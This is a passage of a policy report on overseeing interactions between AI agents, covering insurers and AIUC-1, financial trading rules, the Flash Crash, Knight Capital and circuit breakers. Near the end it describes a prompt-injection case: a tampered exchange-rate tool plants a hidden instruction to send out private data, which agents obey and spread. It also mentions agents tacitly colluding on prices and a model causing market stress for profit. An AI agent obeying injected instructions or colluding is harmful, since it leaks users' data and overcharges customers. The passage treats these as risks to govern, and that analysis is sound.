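Committees could reduce the delay by standardising only what rarely changes, such as the meaning of order terms, the format of logs and the way an agent connects to a shared test environment. A smaller group could then update the test scenarios every few months. Protocol projects already work at about this speed. MCP, for example, went through several revisions in its first year. But the people who choose the scenarios would then hold much of the power, and they would need live traffic data that only operators and deployers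 have.

Large companies can also dominate the drafting, because they can afford to send engineers to meetings for years, while start-ups and consumer groups mostly cannot. This matters a great deal for tacit collusion, because the sellers that profit from high prices and the marketplaces that earn commission on them could quietly agree to leave it out of the tests. It hardly matters for the meaning of "deadline", since almost any agreed definition is better than two.

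Defenders of industry-led standards reply that these companies know the systems best, and that a standard the companies refuse to use protects nobody. Those are good reasons to include them on the committee, but not to let them decide alone. Governments could pay for consumer representatives and independent researchers to attend, and SB 813's mix of safety experts and competing engineers is a small step toward that broader membership. Companies that expect to lose money from a strict test of pricing would still make it hard to adopt.

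Others can partly make up for the lack of enforcement power among standards bodies and auditors, at least when an agent first enters a market. Marketplaces can require certificates, insurers can ask for an audit against a standard such as AIUC-1, and legislators can make audits compulsory, as Illinois has done.

A certifier can withdraw its certificate if an agent starts to fail in live use, but it has no live data of its own, so someone else has to report the failure first. Even after a withdrawal, the agent can keep trading wherever nobody checks its certificate. A marketplace could partly solve this by checking the certificate before every deal, so that a withdrawal would stop the agent from trading there immediately. But the marketplace would need to verify that the certificate belongs to the agent, which requires an identity system that nobody has built yet.

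## Insurers

An insurer that covers an agent has to pay for the damage when the agent goes wrong, while a certifier that approved it may lose some business. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to find out how likely a failure is before it sells the policy. Insurers have long done this with machinery. Hartford Steam Boiler, which now also insures digital risks, started in the 1860s by inspecting boilers and insuring the ones it considered safe.

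### How an insurer assesses an agent

Suppose the company buying server hardware wants insurance against unauthorised purchases by its agent. The insurer asks what the agent may buy, which model it runs on and who can stop it, and may also test the agent. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), the specialist insurer Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities before it offers cover and refuses to insure some uses, such as medical diagnosis.

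The insurer then sets a price. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, the expected annual loss is $10,000, and the premium has to be higher than that. The policy can also contain conditions, such as a cap on each purchase, and the insurer can refuse to pay if the client ignored them. Some insurers want to keep watching the agent after the sale. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk.

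An insurer learns from claims what its tests missed. If one client's agent overspends because it checked its spending limit only at the start, the insurer can require every client's agent to check again before closing a deal, so that other clients avoid the same loss.

The insurer can require its client to hand over logs and settings, but it has no contract with the supplier on the other side of the deal. After it pays a claim, it can often take over the client's right to sue the supplier, and a court may then order the supplier to disclose its records. This process is slow and worthwhile only for large losses.

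An insurer that covers both sides of a deal would have both sets of records, but this would not happen often. If buyers and suppliers choose their insurers independently, an insurer with a fifth of the market covers only one side in 32% of deals and both sides in 4%. In that 4%, it would have better incentives than two separate insurers, which would each blame the other's client for the misread deadline. A single insurer pays no matter which client is at fault, so it wants the cheapest repair.

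Some harms never lead to an insurance claim. If sellers' agents tacitly collude to charge $115 for a $100 heater, the customers have no policy that covers high prices, and the sellers profit. Unless somebody sues the sellers, the collusion costs their insurers nothing, so insurers have hardly any reason to test for it.

### When a thousand policies fail together

Insurance depends on losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer sells a thousand policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $10 million however the losses are related, but the relation determines how bad a bad year can be. For *n* policies, each with probability *p* of a loss *L*, the standard deviation of the total is

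*L* × √(*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*])

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two policies. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if one shared failure triggers all of them.

| | 1,000 policies | 10,000 policies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation, independent losses | $3.1 million | $9.9 million |
| Standard deviation, correlation of 0.01 | $10.4 million | $100 million |
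| Standard deviation, one shared failure | $99.5 million | $995 million |

Selling ten times as many policies makes an insurer's total losses much more predictable relative to their size if the losses are independent, but barely more predictable if the correlation between losses is just 0.01.

The insurer also needs enough money to pay claims in a bad year. The figures here assume that investors want a 10% yearly return on the capital they put at risk, and they ignore the insurer's other costs. If losses are independent, $20 million in premiums and capital covers the claims in all but about one year in several hundred, and the insurer must charge about $10,900 per policy. If all the policies fail together, the insurer usually pays nothing, but about once a century it owes $1 billion. To have that money ready, it must charge about $100,000 per policy, ten times the expected loss.

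Testing lowers that price only slightly. If a joint test led to repairs that halved the chance of the shared failure, the expected loss would fall to $5 million. But the insurer would still need $1 billion for a bad year, so the premium would fall only to about $95,500. Excluding the failure from the policy is far cheaper for the insurer. Insurers therefore tend to avoid covering failures that many agents share, although those failures can do the most damage and most need assessing.

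A joint test is worth more to an insurer when it shows which agents fail together. Suppose the thousand clients were spread evenly over ten models, and tests showed that the models failed independently. The insurer would then need only $200 million to be safe in all but about one year in 9,000, and the premium could drop to about $27,300. An insurer also has reason to want joint tests when competition prevents it from excluding interaction failures, or when it covers so many agents that one fault could ruin it.

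Agents that run on different models may not fail independently, because they can share other weaknesses. In *Agentic AI and the law*, Artzt and deVadoss describe a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig believes an AI agent carried out from beginning to end. The agent got in through a flaw that already had a fix and through credentials nobody had changed. Artzt and deVadoss point out that a machine could cheaply repeat such an attack on thousands of companies with the same weakness.

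### The spread of exclusions

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* relays that Berkley wanted to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and that AIG told the Illinois regulator that events leading to claims would probably become more likely. Tom's Hardware linked the requests to fear of correlated losses.

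Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions define generative AI as any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. This would presumably include an agent that negotiates by writing messages. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects insurers to adopt the exclusions widely, and notes that Berkley has introduced its own exclusion with "Absolute" in the title.

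It is less clear how many insurers apply the exclusions. Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted Verisk's wording or something broader. A more cautious Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, found that AIG and Chubb had the option to use the exclusions. AIG said it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Verisk was also considering a separate exclusion for AI agents. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked their cover.

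Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to avoid those that exclude AI. Much existing cover is "silent", meaning it neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. Aon, another broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. An insurer that covers a risk without having priced it has probably not tested it either.

Cyber policies have changed less. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis from December, finds that insurers have not yet widely added AI exclusions to these policies, so the victim of an attack by somebody else's agent may still have cover. The company that ran the agent is in a weaker position, because its professional liability policy generally pays only if someone alleges that the company did something wrong.

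A misread deadline might go uninsured even without an AI exclusion. Nobody broke into the buyer's systems, so its cyber policy may not cover the late servers. Both agents worked as their makers intended, so it is hard to accuse either company of a wrongful act. Insurers disagree about which type of policy should cover AI losses. Fakti's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence* relays a Reuters report of a conference where different speakers suggested cyber policies, directors' liability policies and a new category. An AXA XL claims manager added that after a breach, an insurer may never know whether anyone used AI.

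### Policies for AI agents

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures companies that build or use models, with limits of up to $50 million for model errors. From January 2027, Cowbell plans to offer small American businesses a policy for losses that occur when AI exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or misdirects a transaction, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. This policy might cover the unauthorised server purchase, depending on the final wording.

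These limits are small compared with what a large developer could owe. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that cover worth billions of dollars "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A policy can still be useful as evidence about an agent's safety, since insurers often simulate the agent's errors before they set a price. But in those simulations the client's agent deals with an invented counterparty, and nothing published suggests that an insurer has tested two developers' real agents together.

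The most developed attempt to combine insurance with testing comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. AIUC publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1. Accredited auditors check a company's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and then decides whether to issue a certificate. Co-founder Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because insurers track what goes wrong and can insist on precautions.

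AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces that month's version of the standard. AIUC-1 calls for outside tests at least every three months for harmful answers, fabricated answers, requests outside the agent's purpose and misuse of tools. It deals with several agents in three places:

- Agents should authenticate one another before they communicate, and their messages should travel over a secure connection.
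- As an optional measure, a company can stop an agent from silently inheriting broad permissions from the agent that gave it a task.
- A company can also choose to log which tasks an agent delegated and what came of them.

These controls would help an investigator find out which agent did what. But the standard does not specify a joint test with a counterparty's agent. A client could list negotiation failures among its high-risk outputs, and outsiders would then have to test for these every quarter, but this would not give the testers access to the supplier's agent. AIUC recommended to the Board that recurring tests of agents in finance include "agent-to-agent interactions", so it could reasonably specify how to test them in the next version of its own standard.

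ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained insurance through AIUC-1 after more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, according to AiNews. By the 3/*n* rule, 5,000 runs of one scenario without a failure would imply a failure rate below 0.06%. But the simulations covered safety, security, reliability and privacy, so each kind of failure had far fewer runs.

AIUC's incentives are mixed. It wants to sell certificates, an interest it discloses to the Board. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by a security company, AIUC earns commission on policies that a partner insurer underwrites instead of bearing the full risk. Part of the commission is contingent, which usually means it depends on how profitable the policies are, so heavy claims would still reduce AIUC's earnings. AIUC warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If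 a thousand insured agents have all passed the same flawed test, the insurer may have increased its own risk of correlated losses.

### How insurers studied mismatched vehicles

American car insurers have worked on a similar problem. In the 1990s, the stiff front structures of many sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and pickup trucks sat higher than those of ordinary cars. In a crash, the larger vehicle rode up over the car's hood and bypassed the part designed to absorb the impact. A car and an SUV could each do well in separate crash tests and still be dangerous when they hit each other.

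Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that crash-tests vehicles, publishes ratings and studies road deaths. It does not need carmakers' consent, because it can buy their vehicles like anyone else. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, asked carmakers to deal with the mismatch, and in 2003 IIHS and two industry associations led meetings to work out how, according to Automotive Fleet.

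*Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement* (Greenwell, 2012), a report for NHTSA, describes a voluntary standard that fifteen manufacturers agreed on. At least half of an SUV's or pickup's main energy-absorbing structure had to overlap at least half of the zone where car bumpers sit, 16 to 20 inches above the ground, or the manufacturer could add a second, lower structure. Manufacturers certified their own vehicles and had until September 2009 to make all but a few exempt types comply.

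In 1989–92, car drivers died in crashes with recent SUVs at a rate 132% higher than in crashes with other recent cars, according to IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* (2019). That gap fell to 59% in 2009–12 and 28% in 2013–16. Pickups remained about two and a half times as likely as cars to be in a crash that killed the other driver.

The agreement accounts for only part of this improvement. IIHS figures reported in Work Truck show that deaths in cars struck by mid-weight SUVs had already fallen by 39% in the decade to 2000–2003, before carmakers had done much about the problem. Seat belts, airbags and SUVs built on car frames all helped. IIHS also attributes the later improvement partly to stronger small cars.

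Greenwell tried to isolate the agreement's effect by comparing the last three model years before each vehicle met the standard with the first three after. He counted deaths in the same calendar years for both groups, so that changes in roads and traffic would affect them equally.

| Vehicle that struck the car | Car-occupant deaths per million registered vehicle-years, before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
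| SUVs | 37.8 | 31.2 | −17% |
| Pickups | 63.2 | 66.3 | +5%, not significant |
| Both together | 48.7 | 44.8 | −8% |

If the earlier death rate had continued, crashes involving the vehicles that met the standard would have killed about 1,337 people in cars. They killed 1,231, about 106 fewer. But only 34 of the 57 models improved, which could have been chance, and Greenwell could not explain why SUVs and pickups differed. He judged that the evidence did not support an "unequivocal conclusion" that the agreement had reduced deaths. IIHS's first estimates were more favourable. HeraldNet's *New SUV designs cut danger to other drivers* reported a drop of nearly 50% in driver deaths when SUVs struck cars from the side, while Greenwell later found a 24% drop in car occupant deaths in such crashes.

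The agreement probably made SUVs less deadly to people in cars. If the 17% estimate is right, the agreement accounts for roughly a third of the fall in SUVs' relative danger between 1989–92 and 2013–16. That is a good result for some meetings and a bumper standard, and no carmaker or insurer had to pay for the research alone.

Agents are harder to study in this way. IIHS can't buy a supplier's agent with the supplier's private instructions, and agents change far more often than bumpers. The researchers also relied on a government census of fatal crashes, which included every vehicle involved, regardless of insurer. No such record exists for failed negotiations between agents. The closest parallel to the bumper problem is the misread deadline, where a common definition could help as a common height did for bumpers.

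### Do insurers reduce risk or only move it?

Legal scholars disagree about how far insurers make their clients safer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often control risk better than governments, because they have claims data and can charge careless clients more. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or incentive to do much. In *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers of company directors did almost nothing to monitor how the companies behaved.

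Much of the disagreement is about whether the insurer can observe a client's care cheaply and keep the benefit of improving it. For ordinary overspending by agents, it can probably do both, because it can check for a spending cap and the cap protects its own client. But the results of a joint test of two widely used agents would also help rival insurers that paid nothing, and an insurer that demanded the test might lose clients to one that didn't.

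*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* urges insurers to reward good practice instead of excluding AI from coverage. This is sensible advice for independent losses, but it may not work for shared ones because the reward can be too small. In the premium example, halving the risk earns a discount of less than 5%.

Insurance can discourage reporting. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse directors' liability cover because of a safety problem that the company had reported internally. He meant this to strengthen a voluntary agreement on controls. But a director who might lose cover over a written warning has a reason to prefer that nobody writes one. A safer rule would protect clients who report a problem promptly, and let the insurer refuse payment only when they hide it or fail to fix it.

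### What insurers would need

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* finds that AI losses are hard to price because insurers have few past claims. Suppose an insurer has a thousand clients, half of them require joint tests, and the tests cut those clients' yearly risk of a claim from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer would need about nine years of claims for a good chance of detecting the difference, and the agents would have changed completely by then. Ten similar insurers that pooled their claims could detect it in about one year.

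Pooled records would have to describe both agents involved in a failure. AIUC has proposed a common classification of AI incidents by source of failure, such as the model, the data, a tool or a third party. A misunderstanding about a deadline between two agents that are both working correctly fits none of these well. The records would need a category for interactions, along with the developer and version of each agent. They should also include near misses, since these are more common than claims.

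The insurers could also share the cost of joint tests, as car insurers do through IIHS. Halving the risk in the thousand-policy example saves $5 million a year, but testing all the pairs in one scenario costs $10 million. No insurer of that size would pay for the tests by itself, but three could split the bill and each come out ahead. Newsmax cites a Deloitte projection that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion by 2032. A 1% levy on that amount would raise $48 million a year, enough to test four or five scenarios.

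Compulsory cover would stop careless deployers from avoiding the levy by going uninsured. A marketplace could require it of every company that registers an agent, or governments could require it by law, as most do for drivers. The rule would need to set minimum terms that include interaction failures, because otherwise companies could comply by buying cheap policies that exclude such failures. It would also need a way to keep start-ups in the market if no insurer would accept them.

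Extreme losses probably also need public money, and some people in the industry have called for it. Artzt and deVadoss point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because no insurer would accept unlimited liability for a nuclear accident. In the thousand-policy example, if the government paid everything above the first $100 million of a shared failure, the insurer could cut its premium from $100,000 to about $10,000. Taxpayers would take on an expected cost of $9 million a year.

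That bargain also weakens the insurer's incentive to test. Because the government covers the rest, a test that halves the chance of the shared failure saves the insurer only $500,000 a year in expected claims instead of $5 million. The government would therefore have to charge for its guarantee and make joint tests a condition of receiving it.

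## Market regulators and the rules for trading algorithms

Financial regulators have long overseen trading algorithms from rival firms, which buy and sell against one another at high speed. No firm can see inside another's program. The regulators license the firms, oversee the exchanges, and can demand records, impose fines and stop a firm from trading. Reid and colleagues call financial markets' circuit breakers the canonical model for halting a failure that spreads among AI agents. Whether finance is also a model for joint tests depends on what its rules require firms to do.

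### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the share markets involved, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the futures markets. Their staffs published a joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length. The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Many of its buyers and sellers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second.

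| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an algorithm |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3% as high-frequency traders sell too |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
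| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-Mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds go through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The figures for 2:41 to 2:45:27 come from *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the trade publication FOW's summary of the joint account.

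The fund's algorithm targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. But high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. If volume rose to 80,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm would try to sell 7,200. These volumes are invented, but the real volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

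The fund's algorithm worked as instructed, and testing it alone would not have shown how the other traders' programs would respond. But the fund had safer options. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the fund could have sold the contracts as a block, used an intermediary or managed the sale itself.

SIPRI's figure of about $1 trillion for the cost of the crash refers to a fall in the market value of shares, and most of it reversed within minutes. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier level, but they did not cancel sales at half the earlier price.

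The causes are still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at the best price before slower traders could reach them. The regulators based part of their own account on an early version of the same paper, so it does not independently support them. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) saw "no one culprit" and noted that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, some people in the business found the official explanation unconvincing.

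In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, an individual trader in London, with placing large orders on the day of the May 2010 flash crash that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The regulators' 2010 report does not mention him, and economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. Investigators had records of every E-Mini trade and the account behind it, and still could not agree on the cause. Whoever owns the safety assessment should expect similar arguments about failures among AI agents, even with complete logs.

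### Knight Capital's eighth server

The best-known trading failure of 2012 was at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August, it spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares it did not want, and lost more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to one server. Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that program on. Knight had also moved the code that signaled to the old program when an order was complete, and had never retested the program. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the exchanges long after the customers'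 orders had been filled, which resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop an order. Other traders were also hurt, as the price moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

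Knight could have prevented its failure without seeing anyone else's software. The SEC suggests a simple check that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The failure resembles the unauthorised server purchase, which a tester could have caught from the buyer's side alone. The Flash Crash is closer to the misread deadline because the fault lay in how the programs interacted.

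### Checks before each order

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. It requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to block any that look erroneous or exceed a credit or capital limit. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight Capital failed. Knight's written limits did not stop the orders, and the SEC found that the chief executive's certificate lacked what the rule required. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost it. The loss was probably a far stronger warning to other brokers than the penalty. If an AI agent's failure costs other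 people money and its owner nothing, the penalty has to provide all the deterrence.

The market access rule would have done little about the Flash Crash. It covers shares and other securities, not futures, and a similar check on E-Mini futures would probably have passed the fund's order, because the order was deliberate and the fund could presumably afford it.

For AI agents, the equivalent is a check of the buyer's current limit just before each deal closes, like the card limit that could have blocked payment for the servers. This check would not detect a misread deadline or tacit collusion, because each order would be within the limit.

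### Must a firm test its algorithm against its rivals'?

The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016 requires trading firms to test each order-placing algorithm before first using it and before every substantial update. The firm checks that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange and does not contribute to disorderly trading, even when the market is under stress. Once a year, the firm also runs its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. It must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately and identify the algorithm behind each one.

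*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) sets the rules for exchanges and other trading venues. A venue must offer its members a way to test their algorithms against disorderly conditions, but members can instead declare that they have tested their algorithms and explain how. The venue does not have to check whether the method was adequate or what the test found.

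Neither regulation requires a firm to test its algorithm against a rival's algorithm. The firm tests against the venue's systems and simulated market conditions, and it can do so in its own test environment, where it has to simulate the other traders itself. Algorithms from two firms might interact in a venue's simulator if both firms used it at the same time, but nobody has to arrange this or study the result.

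American rules do not fill the gap. The market access rule requires controls on each broker's orders. Exchanges also require selected members to join yearly tests of backup systems, but these tests check whether participants can connect after a disaster, not how their trading strategies affect one another.

So finance has the joint evaluation gap too, even though its regulators are far stronger. The trading rules are good evidence that a regulator can impose controls on every firm and venue, but they are not a precedent for the compulsory joint test described earlier.

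Finance can partly manage without one because an exchange sees every order as it arrives, can spot a price collapse within seconds and can sometimes cancel the trades. With agents, the buyer of the servers may not discover the misread deadline for weeks, and by then cancelling the order may not get the servers delivered any sooner.

Opposition from firms is another likely reason. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that trading firms keep their source code where officials could inspect it without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets, and the CFTC dropped the plan in 2020. Companies would probably fight as hard to keep an agent's instructions private. A regulator could instead have the agent run in a sealed environment that records its behaviour, without giving officials a copy of the instructions.

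### Pausing a falling market

In 2010 the main American circuit breaker was set to halt share trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 10%. Preliminary figures from the CFTC and SEC (2010) show the Dow down 9.16% at around 2:45 p.m., and Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' finding that no market-wide circuit breaker tripped that day. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading at that time, because the rule did not apply to falls of that size after 2:30 p.m.

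The five-second pause in the E-Mini worked much better. It gave buyers time to return, and the price soon began to rise. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, each followed by an auction so that traders return at the same time. But the pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, while other exchanges continued trading them.

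The United States now halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading in an individual share also pauses for five minutes on every exchange if its price stays at the edge of a set price band. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, when the pandemic drove share prices down. The pauses for individual shares caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when there were nearly 1,300 of them. Most were in funds that hold many shares, and traders struggled to price a fund while some of its shares were not trading.

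A marketplace for AI agents could copy the circuit breaker, a short pause in trading when prices swing wildly, as they might if thousands of shopping agents switched suppliers together. A circuit breaker would miss slower harm. If sellers' agents raised the price of a heater from $100 to $115 over 20 weeks, the price would climb by only about 0.7% a week, which looks like ordinary inflation in costs. It would also miss errors that don't affect prices, such as a misread deadline.

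### A record of every trade

The regulators published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within two weeks of the Flash Crash, but their joint account took nearly five months. To make such investigations easier, the SEC ordered the exchanges in 2012 to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. This database records every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and options, along with a code for the customer behind it. Brokers and exchanges submit their records by the next morning.

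The exchanges took about 12 years to complete the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US stocks and options. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, the exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020. By 2024 the database cost close to $250 million a year, several times what the SEC had expected. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the cost equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange. Brokers sued because the exchanges could pass their share on to them, and a federal appeals court threw out the formula in July 2025. In early 2025 the SEC also stopped requiring brokers to report the names and addresses of individual customers because of privacy concerns.

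Even the finished database would not record the start of another Flash Crash, because it does not include futures. Its data also arrive too late to stop a crash on the day it happens.

An audit trail for agents would have to link both sides of each deal. It could start with one marketplace and a few types of record, such as orders, delivery dates and spending limits. Collecting every message between agents would cost more and expose far more private information. The law that creates the audit trail should also settle who pays for it, so that companies do not spend years disputing this.

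Regulators also need to let outsiders study the data. In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, used ordinary price records to show that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange hardly ever quoted odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit. This is probably the closest case in finance to the heater sellers' collusion.

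Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate how much high-frequency traders cost slower ones, but the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the team published its first results. A regulator for AI agents should therefore have a legal duty to keep its data open to researchers.

### How well the rules fit AI agents

The rules for trading algorithms depend on features of exchanges that some agent marketplaces share and the open web lacks.

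| What exchanges have | In an agent marketplace | On the open web |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed members whom a regulator can fine or suspend | Registered owners, if the operator checks them | Often no known owner |
| One rulebook for each venue | The operator's terms | No common rules |
| A constantly updated price | Prices for standard goods, but not for a misunderstanding | Nothing comparable |
| Orders in a standard format | Records in the operator's own format | Scattered logs, or none |
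| A venue that can stop all its trading | An operator that can suspend agents on its own platform | Nobody |

A large marketplace with verified owners is fairly close to an exchange, and a government could regulate it similarly by requiring yearly reviews, test facilities, alerts and a published procedure for suspensions. European venues already have to assess every member's compliance once a year and maintain sanctions, including suspension, for members that break the rules.

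Licensing everyone who uses an agent would be impractical, since many users will be consumers. European rules for trading firms suggest an alternative. A broker that lets clients send orders directly to an exchange stays responsible for those orders. It must pass them through its own checks, give each client an identification code and be able to cut a client off. If a client lets others trade through the same connection, the broker must be able to tell their orders apart but need not know who they are.

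Governments could put similar duties on companies that host agents for others. There are far fewer hosts than users, and a host can switch off an agent without finding its owner. But an agent running on somebody's own computer has no host, so this approach would miss some of the agents that are hardest to trace.

### Halting a failure on several platforms

Suppose many companies' agents use the same online tool to look up exchange rates. An attacker changes the tool so that it still returns correct rates but adds a hidden instruction to send private data to a certain address. Some agents obey the instruction, while others include it in a summary for a partner company's agent, which may obey it too. In a similar example from Reid and colleagues, the instruction reaches dozens of organisations that have no business relationship with one another within hours.

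A marketplace that suspends every infected agent on its platform will not stop those on other platforms. The registry that lists the tool can remove it, but copies of the instruction remain in summaries and in agents' memories. A complete response would have to halt activity on several platforms, remove the tool and search for the copies. Reid and colleagues note that each part has a precedent. Exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a faulty release, and computer emergency teams already coordinate the response to cyberattacks. But no single operator can do all three, and operators still lack a common procedure and legal protection for a joint response.

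An operator that halts trading could face claims from sellers for lost business. If competing operators agree to suspend the same company, that company could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Operators therefore have a reason to wait for someone else to act first. American exchanges avoid this problem because they all follow the same SEC-approved rules on when to pause trading in a share.

Agent platforms would similarly need a named official with the power to order a halt, and legal protection for operators that obey in good faith. A halt can itself do harm, for example if it takes a platform offline while a hospital's agent is ordering medicine, so it should expire within hours unless the official renews it. For the same reason, the official should specify which tool or type of transaction to halt, and people should still be able to complete urgent orders by hand.

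Many platforms will also operate in several countries. The Flash Crash involved two regulators from one government, and they still had to reconcile two sets of rules. When agents interact, the marketplace, the host and the tool may each be in a different country. Governments would have to agree in advance to recognise one another's orders, or at least those that impose a short emergency halt.

### Regulators on agents in their own markets

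Financial regulators have so far treated AI agents mostly as the responsibility of the firm that uses them. In December 2025 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers, warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms monitor agents' access and actions. In November 2025 Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines for individual institutions on managing AI risk, including the risks from agents. These measures could prevent another failure like Knight Capital's, but they would not show how one firm's agent affects another's.

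In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looked more closely at interactions and warned that firms with similar models could take similar positions and sell at the same time. It also warned that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it. The committee had not observed either of these events. AIUC went further by advising the Financial Stability Board to test interactions between agents, but AIUC is a company that sells certificates, not a regulator.

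Proposals for a comparable regulator of agents outside finance are still vague. SIPRI wants behavioural norms forming a "social contract" for agents, but does not say who would enforce them. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that EU legal experts want system-wide kill switches or circuit breakers. Reid and colleagues mention decentralised forms of governance, though nobody has tried them at scale. The regulator that British MPs have proposed could perhaps take on the work, if its powers covered groups of products as well as single ones.

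### Powers for a regulator of agent markets

A market regulator for agents would need most of the powers that financial regulators have, and some that they lack:

- **Licensing.** It could license large marketplaces and hosts, and withdraw the licence of one that ignores its rules.
- **Records.** It could require both sides of a deal to keep their records in a common format and hand them over after a failure.
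- **Joint tests.** It could order several developers and deployers to bring the agents they really use into one test. Neither the market access rule nor the European regulations give a financial regulator this power.
- **Repairs.** It could order one company to change its agent or, in cases of tacit collusion, all the sellers in a market to change theirs at once.
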